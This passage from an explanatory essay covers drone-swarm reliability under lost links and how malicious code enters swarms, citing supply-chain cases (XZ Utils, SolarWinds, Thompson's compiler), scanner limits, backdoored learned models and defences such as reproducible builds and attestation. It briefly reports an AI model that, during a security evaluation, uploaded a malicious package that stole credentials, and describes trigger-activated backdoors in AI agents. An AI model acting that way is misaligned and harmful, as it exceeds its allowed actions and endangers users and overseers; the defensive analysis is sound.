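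No number of acknowledgements can guarantee agreement when any message may be lost. If some exchange of messages could, there would be a shortest one that did. Whoever sends its last message can't know whether it arrives, and so must act the same way in either case. The receiver must then make the matching choice even if the message never comes. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after a version in which two generals try to agree on a time of attack through messengers the enemy may capture.

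Engineers can make disagreement between robots rare by repeating messages. If the radio loses half of all messages at random, the chance of losing all ten copies of a message is 1 in 1,024. But repetition doesn't help during a partition, when the radio loses every copy sent between the separated groups.

The CAP theorem sets a related limit on shared records. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, as Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, recount, and Gilbert and Lynch themselves proved it two years later. The letters stand for three properties:

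- Consistency: anyone who consults the record gets its latest entry, as if there were only one copy.
- Availability: every request eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance: the system keeps working as promised even when the network loses messages.

No system can guarantee all three. Suppose a search swarm's shared list marks sector 7 as unsearched when the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate. A robot in the northern group searches sector 7 and updates its copy of the list. A robot in the southern group then checks whether the sector still needs searching. It has received the same messages it would have received if the northern group had done nothing, so if it answers now, it must answer "unsearched", which is wrong. It could wait instead, and *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that a system that insists on a single consistent record may have to delay operations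 until the partition ends. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, lost messages alone can cause this problem, even without a full partition.

Gilbert and Lynch treat the theorem as one case of a wider trade-off between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). A database can safely wait, but a drone that waits in the air uses up its battery.

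In the search swarm, acting on an old list only makes two robots search the same sector. The consequences are more serious if the software passes a lost drone's targets to other drones, as Nemyx does. A simple rule of that kind could lead each half of a divided swarm to treat the other half as destroyed and take over all its targets.

Designers can choose which property to give up. They can use a majority rule, under which only a group with more than half the robots may act on shared matters. If eight robots split into five and three, the five carry on and the three wait. If they split evenly, all eight wait. If an enemy destroys four of the eight, the remaining four also wait, because they can't tell destroyed robots from unreachable ones. Designers can instead divide the territory before takeoff, which leaves the groups with less to agree on but also less free to adapt.

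*A novel resilient and reconfigurable swarm management scheme* describes a design that lets each group continue as a separate, smaller swarm, and tests it in an emulator (software that imitates the drones). Scaleout's design also favours availability. Its drones store their sightings and share them when a link returns, so their records can differ until then. Merging the lists of sightings is fairly easy, but if one group has attacked a building after the operator told the other group to spare it, no later exchange of messages can undo the attack.

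### Counting the ways links can fail

A swarm of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise links. If each link is either on or off, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of links at any moment.

| Robots | Pairwise links | On-off patterns at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 |
| 10 | 45 | About 35 trillion |
| 20 | 190 | About 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ |

Testing all 268 million patterns of working and failed links among eight robots would take eight and a half years at one test per second. In about 17 million of them, at least one robot has no route to some of the others, even through intermediate robots. Including the eight links to the human controller would raise the total to about 69 billion. These totals cover only a single moment, and the order in which links fail can matter. Two successive moments give 2⁵⁶ combinations, or about 72 quadrillion, for the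 28 links between robots alone.

These figures somewhat overstate the work. Many patterns are unlikely, since robots flying side by side can usually receive each other's signals. If the robots were interchangeable, a tester could also count patterns as the same when they differ only in which robot is which, leaving only 12,346 for eight robots. But robots mid-mission have different positions, tasks and battery levels, so it may matter a great deal which of them is cut off. A tester has to select some patterns and argue that the rest would give the same results.

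### Whether to carry on or stop

Software that simply stops when it loses its controller is easier to check. A program that only lands the drone has few behaviours to test, and a drone on the ground can't attack the wrong target. Ground robots can often just halt. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers decentralised swarms the most resistant to jamming but says that this comes at the expense of human control. It also claims that the collective behaviour of swarms cannot be verified or validated at all. That seems too strong, because Winfield and colleagues stated an exact requirement for the alpha algorithm and modelled the swarm mathematically. Still, the more choices the software makes without a person, the more somebody has to check beforehand.

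The main argument for carrying on is that an aircraft can't stop without coming down somewhere. In a coal mine, a crashed drone's battery could ignite methane, so flying out unaided may be safer than landing at once, even where nobody is nearby. It would also be safer for a swarm above a crowd to find an empty field. Armed forces have another reason to carry on, because stopping gives whoever jammed the signal what they wanted and may let them collect the drones.

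Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks which actions should continue. While the link is down, software could keep the swarm flying, avoid collisions and look for a safe place to land, but block irreversible actions such as releasing a weapon. This looks like a good rule for civil swarms, which seldom need to do anything irreversible in a hurry. Armed forces have reason to resist it, because jamming could then disarm a swarm even without grounding it. US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons has provisions on lost communications, and a UN expert group concluded that the laws of war require human judgement and control, according to Tom's Hardware. The person who drew the Swedish map exercised some judgement before the flight, but it is much less clear whether that would be enough if civilians entered the area after the link failed.

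### What testers and overseers lose

*Collision during swarming*, a report from the British aviation safety programme CHIRP, describes an incident in which several of 638 light-show drones left formation while returning from a test display. The pilot sent an emergency hold command, which stopped every drone. When the same drones strayed again during the descent, the crew landed the fleet in order of height. Three drones had broken arms, but none left the permitted area. The operator traced the fault to flat batteries in the controller unit. Without a working link to the drones, the pilot could not have stopped the fleet or changed the landing order.

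Testers rely on the same ability to intervene. To test a complete loss of contact, they must either give up that ability or keep a separate emergency channel, which means the swarm is not completely out of contact. A device on each drone that ends the flight at a set boundary would avoid this problem. PX4 can do this, but its developers leave the function off by default because cutting the motors in flight is dangerous.

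Tests with real jamming are also hard to arrange. In the United States they need official approval because they interfere with satellite positioning or communications, and Albon reports that most small companies have no access to a suitable range. Engineers can instead make the software ignore incoming messages, which checks the programmed response to a lost link but doesn't reproduce the patchy reception or loss of positioning that a jammer would cause.

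The ground station also stops receiving data just when testers most want to know what the swarm is doing. Each drone can keep a log on board, but testers can read it only if they recover the drone. Logs from drones that failed are the most likely to be missing, so the surviving logs may make the swarm's performance look better than it was.

If a swarm has split, a recall order reaches only the robots still in contact, and the operator can't be sure which ones those are. Nemyx's swarm-wide shutdown mechanism presumably has the same limit, because a shutdown order is also a message. Designers could have each order expire unless the operator renews it, say every ten minutes. An onboard clock can enforce this without any link, but an enemy could then end the mission by jamming for ten minutes. Until the order expires, nobody can observe or correct the robots that have lost contact, which would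 also make a lost link a convenient trigger for malicious code.

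## How malicious code could enter a swarm unnoticed

Before malicious code can take advantage of a lost link, someone has to get it onto the robots. They could tamper with the software at any stage, from writing the code to giving the robots their missions. Programmers write source code, the human-readable form of a program, and combine it with libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code from elsewhere. A compiler translates both into instructions that a processor runs. The result is a software image, the complete package that goes onto each robot. Updates later replace the image, and a ground station gives the robots their missions.

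| Entry point | What it is | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program as its authors write it | An employee, a contractor, or an intruder using an employee's account |
| Borrowed libraries | Outside code, often free | Anyone the library's maintainers trust |
| Build tools | Compilers and other programs that produce the image | The toolmaker, or an intruder on the build computer |
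| Update channel | Servers and links that deliver new versions | An intruder on the server |
| Ground station | The operator's computer or tablet | Its maker, maintenance staff, or an intruder |
| Mission files | Routes, boundaries and tasks for one operation | Anyone who prepares or transfers them |
| Learned models | Patterns acquired from training data | Whoever supplies the data or the finished model |
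| Chips | Processors and radios, with their built-in programs | The designer, the factory or a distributor |

The best-documented cases come from ordinary computing, which uses the same kinds of tools.

### Borrowed code

A programmer who hides malicious code in a company's own source code risks a colleague reading it. Companies usually check borrowed libraries less closely, and one library often depends on several others.

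Many versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free compression package. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first contribution in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, then pressed the overworked volunteer in charge to share control, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a back door that let an attacker run commands on some Linux computers without logging in. Part of the back door was in the packaged release but not in the project's public source code, so reading the public code alone would not have revealed all of it.

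The back door was found because it slowed computers down. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a rejected login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who was not a security researcher, had been puzzled by this and other odd errors for weeks before tracing them to XZ Utils on 28 March. That was 33 days after the release and 29 months after Jia Tan's first contribution. Few finished Linux versions had adopted the release by then.

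Other attempts through libraries are much quicker. In July 2026, during a botched security evaluation, one of Anthropic's Claude AI models built a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public index of Python libraries. CERT.at's *End-of-Day report* (2026) relays that the package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company. Python is common in robotics, so a swarm developer could install such a package by mistake.

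### Build tools

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading source code can't rule out a back door. Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson made the compiler also insert the malicious code whenever it translated a new version of itself. That code could then be removed from the compiler's source, leaving the source of both programs clean, but each new compiler still contained it and still put the back door into the login program.

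An inspector could therefore read every line of a swarm's local rules and of the compiler's source without seeing all the instructions the robots will run. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". This is more useful as a warning than as a literal rule, which would exclude practically every swarm. Evidence about source code applies to the robots only if there is also evidence about the tools used to turn it into the program they run.

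Thompson built his compiler, and colleagues in another Unix group took a copy from a research machine without knowing what was in it. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalls that the compiler grew by one byte each time they recompiled it, because of a mistake in the hidden code. They experimented until they broke the part of the code that copied itself, and may never have understood what they had found.

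Intruders attacked customers of SolarWinds, which sells the network management program Orion, through the company's build system. SolarWinds found that the intruders did a trial run in October 2019 and later inserted malicious code while the company's computers were building Orion. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) reports that customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June 2020, and that the US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received the code. The intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them, including nine federal agencies.

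SolarWinds learned of the malicious code from the security firm FireEye. The intruders had already removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, still undetected, according to SolarWinds. FireEye detected an intrusion into its own network that November, according to GAO. Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* says FireEye warned SolarWinds on 12 December, more than eight months after the first tampered updates went out. SolarWinds' early timeline of the attack began in September 2019, but its chief executive later said that the intruders had been inside since January of that year.

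A digital signature lets a device check that an update comes from the holder of a secret key and has not changed since it was signed, but it cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. Help Net Security's *Firmware-level Android backdoor found on tablets from multiple manufacturers* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a back door in the firmware (the built-in software) of several brands of tablet. Every infected file they analysed had a valid signature. They think the back door entered while the firmware was being built, possibly without the brands' knowledge. The case is relevant to drones because many operators use an Android tablet as a ground station.

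### The update channel and the ground station

The clearest drone case became public in November 2026. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the target was Quantum Systems, which supplies Ukraine and the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Intruders disguised a malicious program as an update to QBase, which operators use to plan flights of the company's Vector reconnaissance drone. RMF24's *Flota niemieckiej armii była uziemiona. Cyberatak na producenta dronów* reports that the false update went to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, not directly to the drones. Inspectors noticed it because nobody had scheduled an update.

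Quantum Systems has confirmed that it detected an attack in late October, and says that it contained the threat and that users face no risk. According to UA.News' *Quantum Systems reports cyberattack in Germany*, *Der Spiegel* reported that the Bundeswehr temporarily grounded all its drones from the company, but the defence ministry would not comment on a similar report. Three German security agencies are investigating, according to РБК-Украина's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems*.

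The inspectors' check worked because the update came when none was expected. It would not have caught malicious code inside an expected update, which is what SolarWinds' customers received. Nothing malicious seems to have reached the aircraft, but a tampered planning program could do harm from the ground. It could change a boundary or a search area in a mission file, and the drones would then carry out the wrong mission. Their own software would still be correct, so an inspector who examined only the drones would find nothing wrong.

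Two other incidents involved update channels, but neither has produced evidence of tampered drone software. In July 2025, hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", a Russian firmware that adapts consumer drones for military use. They displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers called the risk of hidden code extremely low and, according to an analysis from Tufts University, later verified the firmware installed in the week before the attack. That check is somewhat reassuring, but the intruders at SolarWinds were inside for much longer than a week.

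The second incident affected CubePilot, an Australian company whose guidance hardware goes to Ukraine and elsewhere, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of “security incident”* (2026). On 24 July 2026, someone took control of the internet address records for one of its sites and could intercept traffic to its systems. The company told customers not to install firmware downloaded during the attack and began checking its published firmware images, according to ThreatCluster's *CubePilot Faces DNS Hijacking Attack, User Credentials Compromised* (2026).

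No public case from 2025 or 2026 confirms that an outsider hid malicious code on the robots of a working swarm. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it has not happened, because few swarms are in service and armed forces have reasons to keep such a discovery secret.

Suspicion of malicious code already affects policy. In December 2025, the US communications regulator stopped authorizing new foreign-made drones. The Chinese manufacturer DJI is challenging the decision in court and has published an assessment by the US security firm OnDefend. Tom's Hardware's *Independent cyber audit finds zero malware or backdoors in DJI drones* reports that OnDefend tested two models for five months and found no back doors. The result doesn't apply to DJI's other models or to software it has not yet written.

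### Learned models and chips

A learned model may consist of millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Someone who controls part of its training data can teach it to respond wrongly to a particular kind of image while it performs normally on others. Reading the numbers usually won't reveal this, because they don't correspond to instructions the way lines of source code do. A drone maker that downloads a finished model and adapts it may never see the original training data.

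Malicious code could also be hidden in the robots' chips. Processors contain microcode, which controls how they carry out each instruction, and radios often run their own programs. Thompson thought a well-installed fault in microcode would be almost impossible to detect. GAO warns that threats can enter hardware during manufacturing, assembly or distribution. Tampering with a chip probably takes more money and access than tampering with an update, so it is a more realistic concern for a military swarm than for one that inspects crops.

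### What is particular to swarms

Suppose a task needs eight working robots out of ten, and each robot has a 1 per cent chance of carrying tampered software, a figure invented for illustration because nobody has a good way to estimate it. If the robots got their software independently, the k-out-of-N formula gives the task about a 1 in 8,800 chance of failing. If they all get the same software image, either all ten are clean or all ten are compromised, and the chance rises to 1 in 100. Spare robots therefore help little against a tampered image that the whole swarm shares.

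Shared platforms extend this problem across different kinds of robot. РБК-Украина reports that Quantum Systems has connected its new sea drones to MOSAIC UXS, a platform that already links its air and ground systems. A fault in such a platform could affect boats and aircraft together, though nothing suggests that the intruders reached MOSAIC UXS.

Some swarms may also receive new software after launch. *Securing emergent behaviour in swarm robotics* (Chen and Ng, 2021) describes designs in which a central controller broadcasts updates to the whole swarm, or a "master" robot triggers updates in its neighbours. After such an update, the robots would no longer be running the software that an inspector approved before launch.

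Robots also act on one another's messages. In the later version of the alpha algorithm, for example, each robot uses its neighbours' lists to decide whether to turn back, so false lists could mislead robots whose own software is correct. Encryption and signatures can exclude outsiders who lack the swarm's keys, but not a corrupted robot that has genuine keys, which Chen and Ng call an insider. Insiders include robots that leave the factory with malicious code.

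Chen and Ng propose that robots keep signed records of which other robots they meet and compare these records. A robot comes under suspicion if it makes false reports or disappears for a while, as it might if someone captured and altered it. The scheme assumes that the central controller that installs the software is trustworthy and that only a small fraction of the robots are corrupt. Malicious code in the shared software image would break both assumptions. Checking for disappearances would not reveal the code either, because nobody would have to capture a robot to install it.

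Open swarms, which robots can join or leave during operation, are easier still to infiltrate. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) expect such swarms to become useful as robots from different owners share the same spaces. They are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which an adversary invents many identities to gain influence. If a swarm of eight robots decides by majority, nine invented members could outvote the real robots.

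Zakir and colleagues also simulated swarms of eight robots that estimated how much of a floor was white. An existing defence ignored any report too far from the group's current estimate. It worked when the swarm started out healthy and robots sending crudely false reports joined one at a time. But when half the robots sent false reports from the start, they pulled the estimate towards zero, and the defence then rejected the reports of honest newcomers. The simulation is small and the task is simple, but it shows that a filter based on agreement can protect dishonest robots instead of honest ones. Zakir and colleagues propose a voting system to remove bad robots, with a probation period for newcomers.

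Researchers have paid fairly little attention to these threats. In *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm*, Sargeant (2019) classifies attacks on swarms, including eavesdropping, impersonation and physical tampering. He observes that most swarm research assumes a benign environment. Seven years later, Zakir and colleagues still describe security as largely an afterthought in the field.

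Researchers also disagree on whether a swarm could recognize an attack. Sargeant's simulations suggest that a swarm can detect known attack patterns, but that looking for unusual behaviour in general does not work. Chen and Ng cite an argument that neither approach works, because erratic movement may be a legitimate part of emergent behaviour. Even if Sargeant is right, somebody has to describe the attack in advance, which is hard for code whose purpose is unknown.

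### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Tests miss hidden code unless they happen to include its trigger, and the number of possible triggers can be enormous. Suppose hidden code acts only when a 64-digit binary number matches a value its author chose. That number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

That figure assumes the tester never repeats a value. With values drawn at random, some come up more than once, and the chance of a match after n attempts is

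P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/2⁶⁴).

After a full year, the chance is about 0.17 per cent. After 585 years it is still only about 63 per cent.

Even with many more computers, trying every value could take centuries. A million computers, each trying a billion values a second, could go through the whole range in about five hours. That speed is plausible for comparing two numbers, but far too fast for running flight software with each value and watching what it does. If each computer managed a thousand such runs a second, the million computers would again need 585 years.

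Some triggers, such as a date, are much easier to find. A tester could set a simulated swarm's clock to each of the 7,305 dates in a twenty-year period. If the trigger also depends on location, and the map has 10,000 squares, there are about 73 million combinations to simulate, which is a lot but not impossible. The tester would still have to guess that the trigger depended on date and location.

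The SolarWinds code stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, according to GAO, so a customer who tested the update for ten days would have seen nothing wrong. The back door in XZ Utils stayed inactive until the attacker sent hidden commands. Ordinary logins still worked, so a login test would have passed.

People discovered these back doors through side effects: a slow login, a compiler that grew by a byte, an intrusion at a customer and, at Quantum Systems, an update that arrived off schedule. These are only the cases that came to light, and a back door without such side effects would have been less likely to be found. However, someone who reads the code may spot a suspicious comparison without having to guess the number that satisfies it.

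## What inspecting and scanning the code can establish

Software can automate much of the search for hidden triggers in code. No scanner can be right about every program, but the proof of this does not rule out weaker but useful tools.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, meaning programs that infect other programs. The proof works by contradiction:

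1. Suppose someone has a perfect detector, D. Given the code of any program, D eventually outputs "virus" or "not a virus", and it is always right.
2. Someone else writes a program, CV, that contains a copy of D and begins by running it on CV's own code.
3. If D outputs "virus", CV infects nothing. If D outputs "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. In the first case D has condemned a harmless program, and in the second it has passed a real virus. D is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect.

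The argument also works if CV flies a drone out of its permitted area instead of infecting something. Henry Gordon Rice had already proved a more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under Rice's theorem, any property of what programs do is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

No scanner can determine, for every possible drone program, whether it will ever switch off the motors in flight. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program P, whether P eventually finishes. If such a scanner existed, someone could write drone software that first runs P, without giving it access to the motors, and then switches them off. The software would switch off the motors only if P finished, so the scanner could be used to determine whether any P finishes.

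These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory, which no drone has. In principle, a scanner could check every state a real program's memory can take. But a chip with 256 kilobytes of memory has 2^2,097,152 possible states, a number more than 600,000 digits long, so an exhaustive search is hopeless for ordinary flight software.

Even perfect detection of a behaviour would not establish whether it was malicious. Cohen points out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under the definition in the proof, even though it is working as intended. Similarly, the emergency shutdown in Nemyx could be a safety feature or a back door.

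### What the result leaves possible

The contradiction arises only for a detector that takes any program as input, always reaches a verdict and never makes a mistake. A detector can exist if any one of these requirements is dropped.

A scanner may output "unknown" when it can't decide. A cautious buyer would then reject every program marked "unknown", including some harmless ones. A scanner that always output "unknown" would never be wrong, so a scanner's usefulness depends on how often it reaches a verdict on the software people actually write. Some AI tools work roughly this way. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the company's malware-analysis agent has a built-in check that makes it flag what is merely suspicious and stop when it lacks further evidence.

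A buyer can also narrow the range of programs by making the supplier use a restricted language. The Linux operating system does this for small programs that users load into its core. It loads a program only if an automatic checker can show that the program will finish and won't access memory it isn't allowed to use.

Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, so a scanner can still check what the program's text contains. The alpha algorithm needs a count of neighbours, a collision sensor, a timer and a source of random numbers. An inspector could require that the layer running it have no access to the calendar date or satellite positioning, and a scanner could confirm this if the language offers no indirect route to them. Code hidden in that layer could not then wait for a particular date or place. It could still count the minutes since takeoff or react to a pattern of radio messages,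 and code hidden in the navigation layer could still wait for a particular place, because that layer needs the robot's position.

Finally, people can examine one program at a time instead of seeking a general method. Cohen describes a virus whose first line is always 1234567, so a scanner can find it by looking for that line. An attacker who knows about the scanner changes the line to 123456, and the defender has to respond. Cohen concludes that every virus has a detector that catches it and every detector has a virus that evades it. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the situation isn't hopeless and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice. But attackers have a lasting advantage because they can test malicious code against any scanner on the market before releasing it.

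### How much planted code the scanners find

Some of the best recent results come from comparing a new version of a program with the old one. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents LILY, a tool that spends ten minutes running the new version on inputs it keeps altering, a technique called fuzzing. LILY records the kinds of request each run makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm if a run makes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input.

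One test case was a real back door from 2011 in vsFTPd, a file-transfer program. Anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)" got full control of the computer. The tampered release differed from the previous one in 1,407 lines, and LILY's report pointed to seven of them.

Swarm makers also buy components without source code, and inspectors can examine these only in compiled form. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, planted back doors in four open-source network programs and gave AI agents the compiled versions, without the source code, and tools to translate them into a readable form. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes two tests on Windows files, one on known drivers and the other on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's automated tools could classify.

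| Tool and material | Malicious code found | False alarms on clean software |
|---|---|---|
| LILY, single code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| LILY, whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Project Ire, known drivers | 83% | 2% |
| Project Ire, unclassified files | 26% | 4% |

The rows for compiled programs come from Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the ranking that accompanies the experiment by Grabowski and colleagues. The models tested date from the winter of 2025–26, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures are better read as a lower limit on what AI can do now. But the back doors were fairly easy, and Grabowski and colleagues think a skilled person would spot them without much trouble.

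In one of the failures, Claude Opus 4.6 found the planted function in a program that assigns network addresses and noted that it ran commands. The model treated this as a normal feature without checking where the commands came from, which was whoever had sent the network message. A reviewer therefore has to find the right lines and also judge whether they belong there.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models, most of them fairly small, and found the same weakness. The models caught most malicious packages but often flagged harmless ones too. They recognised familiar code patterns well but missed signs that depended on the wider context or the author's intentions.

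Repeating a search can help a good deal. LILY did worst on releases of an image library, where a single run found the back door 39 per cent of the time. If runs are independent, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But repetition helps only if the altered inputs have some chance of hitting the trigger. In the projects that Kokkonis and colleagues studied, fuzzing reached on average about a third of the changed lines that it could in principle have run. They acknowledge that a cryptographic check like the one in XZ Utils can keep a back door inactive during the search, though code that no test reaches may itself attract attention.

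LILY also searches only for what has changed. *ROSA* (2025) describes a related tool for software that may already contain a back door. The tool found all 17 back doors in a test collection, in an hour and a half on average.

False alarms matter because malicious code is rare. Suppose one release in a thousand contains a back door. Out of 100,000 releases, LILY would catch about 83 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 4,300 false alarms, so only one alarm in 53 would be real. That might be too many false alarms for an organisation that distributes thousands of programs. A swarm maker that takes in fifty outside releases a year would have about two false alarms, each pointing to fewer than a dozen lines, which seems a manageable amount to check.

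These detection rates may not carry over to swarms. The test programs were mostly servers, file readers and Windows drivers, where malicious code tends to do something conspicuous, such as giving an outsider control of the computer. LILY relies on this, since it looks for unusual requests to the operating system. Malicious code in a swarm might only need to change a number in a local rule, which would leave the robot's requests unchanged. An inspector who knows the rule might notice the wrong number, but a general-purpose scanner doesn't have the correct one to compare it with.

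Human readers are not obviously better at this. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* describes a small 2024 experiment in which ten programmers worked with an AI assistant that suggested malicious code. Nine accepted at least one of the two planted suggestions, and there was no clear evidence that those with security experience did better. But the programmers were trying to finish a task, and an auditor who expects sabotage would read more carefully. Michał Kowalczyk, who helped design the test on compiled programs, is known for finding malicious code in Polish trains, but that investigation began with a suspicious malfunction.

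### How AI has changed the odds

AI has probably made more difference to the search for accidental flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in the spring. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that the project found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

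Results vary widely between programs. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that Mythos had found one minor bug in it and reported several that weren't real. The security company Palo Alto Networks had a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent with Mythos and two other models. The rate fell once the models had information about the systems they were searching.

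Finding accidental flaws also helps against malicious code, because an insider can disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake, such as a missing check on the length of a message. A tool that finds the mistake protects the swarm whether or not someone made it on purpose, but its report can't establish whether the supplier acted maliciously.

Repairs have not kept up with the discoveries. The industry group Cloud Security Alliance counted 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source developers by 22 May 2026. Of these, 97 had a confirmed repair. The count was early, since developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but Anthropic acknowledges that some developers asked it to slow down because they couldn't write repairs fast enough.

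Attackers can use the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the observation that another company's model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. In November, Google described an AI system that compared website software before and after each published repair, worked out what the repair had fixed, and attacked sites that hadn't installed it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that the system did this without human direction.

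Every repair to a certified swarm's software may require recertification. Until that is done, the swarm either stays on the ground or flies with a flaw that the published repair has revealed. Details of a flaw can also leak well before a repair is ready, as Sundararajan's *Black October* reports of two critical flaws in the web language PHP that researchers found with the help of AI.

On balance, AI seems to help developers who scan the whole stack before release and can issue fixes within days, but it may have made things worse for those whose approval process takes months.

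### Back doors in learned models

All these tools search for instructions, but a learned model consists mostly of numbers, and a back door in it can be very small. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that changing as few as six neurons, the simple computing units in a model, was enough to make AI agents execute commands when a trigger appeared.

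A buyer with a trustworthy copy of the original can detect such an edit by comparing the two files, but the comparison won't expose a back door that was in the original. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, whoever trains a model can give it a back door that no practical test of its answers will reveal.

In later work, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a back door without detecting it. The idea is easiest to follow when the correct answer, f(x), is a linear function of the input, so that

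f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of giving the model the input x, which might contain a trigger, the user picks r at random, gives the model x + r and r separately, and subtracts the answers. If the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, x + r is just as random as r. Whoever planted the trigger in x therefore has no influence on what the model receives.

If the model is wrong on at most 1 per cent of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three attempts reduces the chance of error to about 0.12 per cent. The method does not require access to the model's parameters and works even if the back door is undetectable.

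However, its guarantee is proven only for tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody has shown that recognising a vehicle in a camera image is such a task, and adding random numbers to the image would normally ruin it. The result is promising for a drone's vision system but does not yet provide a defence.

### From the source code to the software image

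Reproducible builds are a way to check that a robot's software image came from the source code an inspector audited. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical image. Ordinary builds often differ for innocent reasons, such as the compiler inserting the current time or a folder name, so developers first have to remove these differences.

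Two organisations can then build the image on separate computers and compare the results. If an independent party had done this for SolarWinds' Orion, the independent image would have lacked the intruders' code, and the mismatch would have been visible before customers installed the software. The same comparison would have helped with XZ Utils, because a build from the public source code would not have matched the packaged release.

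If both organisations use the same compromised compiler, as in Thompson's demonstration, their images match and both contain the back door. David A. Wheeler developed a check for this, called diverse double-compiling, which needs a second compiler of unrelated origin:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the source code of the suspect compiler. The result is a new compiler, which should do the same job as the suspect one, although its instructions will differ.
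2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Let the suspect compiler translate its own source code, and compare its output with the result of step 2.

If the suspect compiler inserts no hidden code and its builds are reproducible, the two files are identical. Hidden code would make them differ unless the second compiler inserted the same code, so an adversary would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in a matching way.

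To rebuild a swarm's software and compare it with the shipped version, someone outside the company needs the source code and build tools. Suppliers of radios and flight controllers may refuse to share them, or share them only under strict conditions. Even if the two versions match, the source code itself could contain malicious code, so it still needs an audit.

### Attestation of a single robot

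The next thing to establish is that each robot is running the approved image. Attestation does this with a cryptographic exchange between the robot and a verifier, usually the operator's computer:

1. Challenge: the verifier sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
2. Measurement: a protected part of the robot's chip calculates a fingerprint of the installed software. Changing a single bit of the software gives a completely different fingerprint.
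3. Signed reply: the protected part signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a secret key that the rest of the robot's software can't read.
4. Comparison: the verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved image.

The random number prevents a compromised robot from replaying a reply recorded before the tampering, and the protected key prevents it from forging a new one. Both protections fail if an attacker can extract the key from a captured robot, or if the chip's designer included a backdoor.

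Measuring a robot's software is hard to time when the robot is already moving. On a simple chip, the measurement may have to run without interruption, since malicious code could otherwise move around in memory to avoid it. A drone can't suspend its flight control for two seconds, so it has to attest its software on the ground or carry a chip that can measure the software while the software runs.

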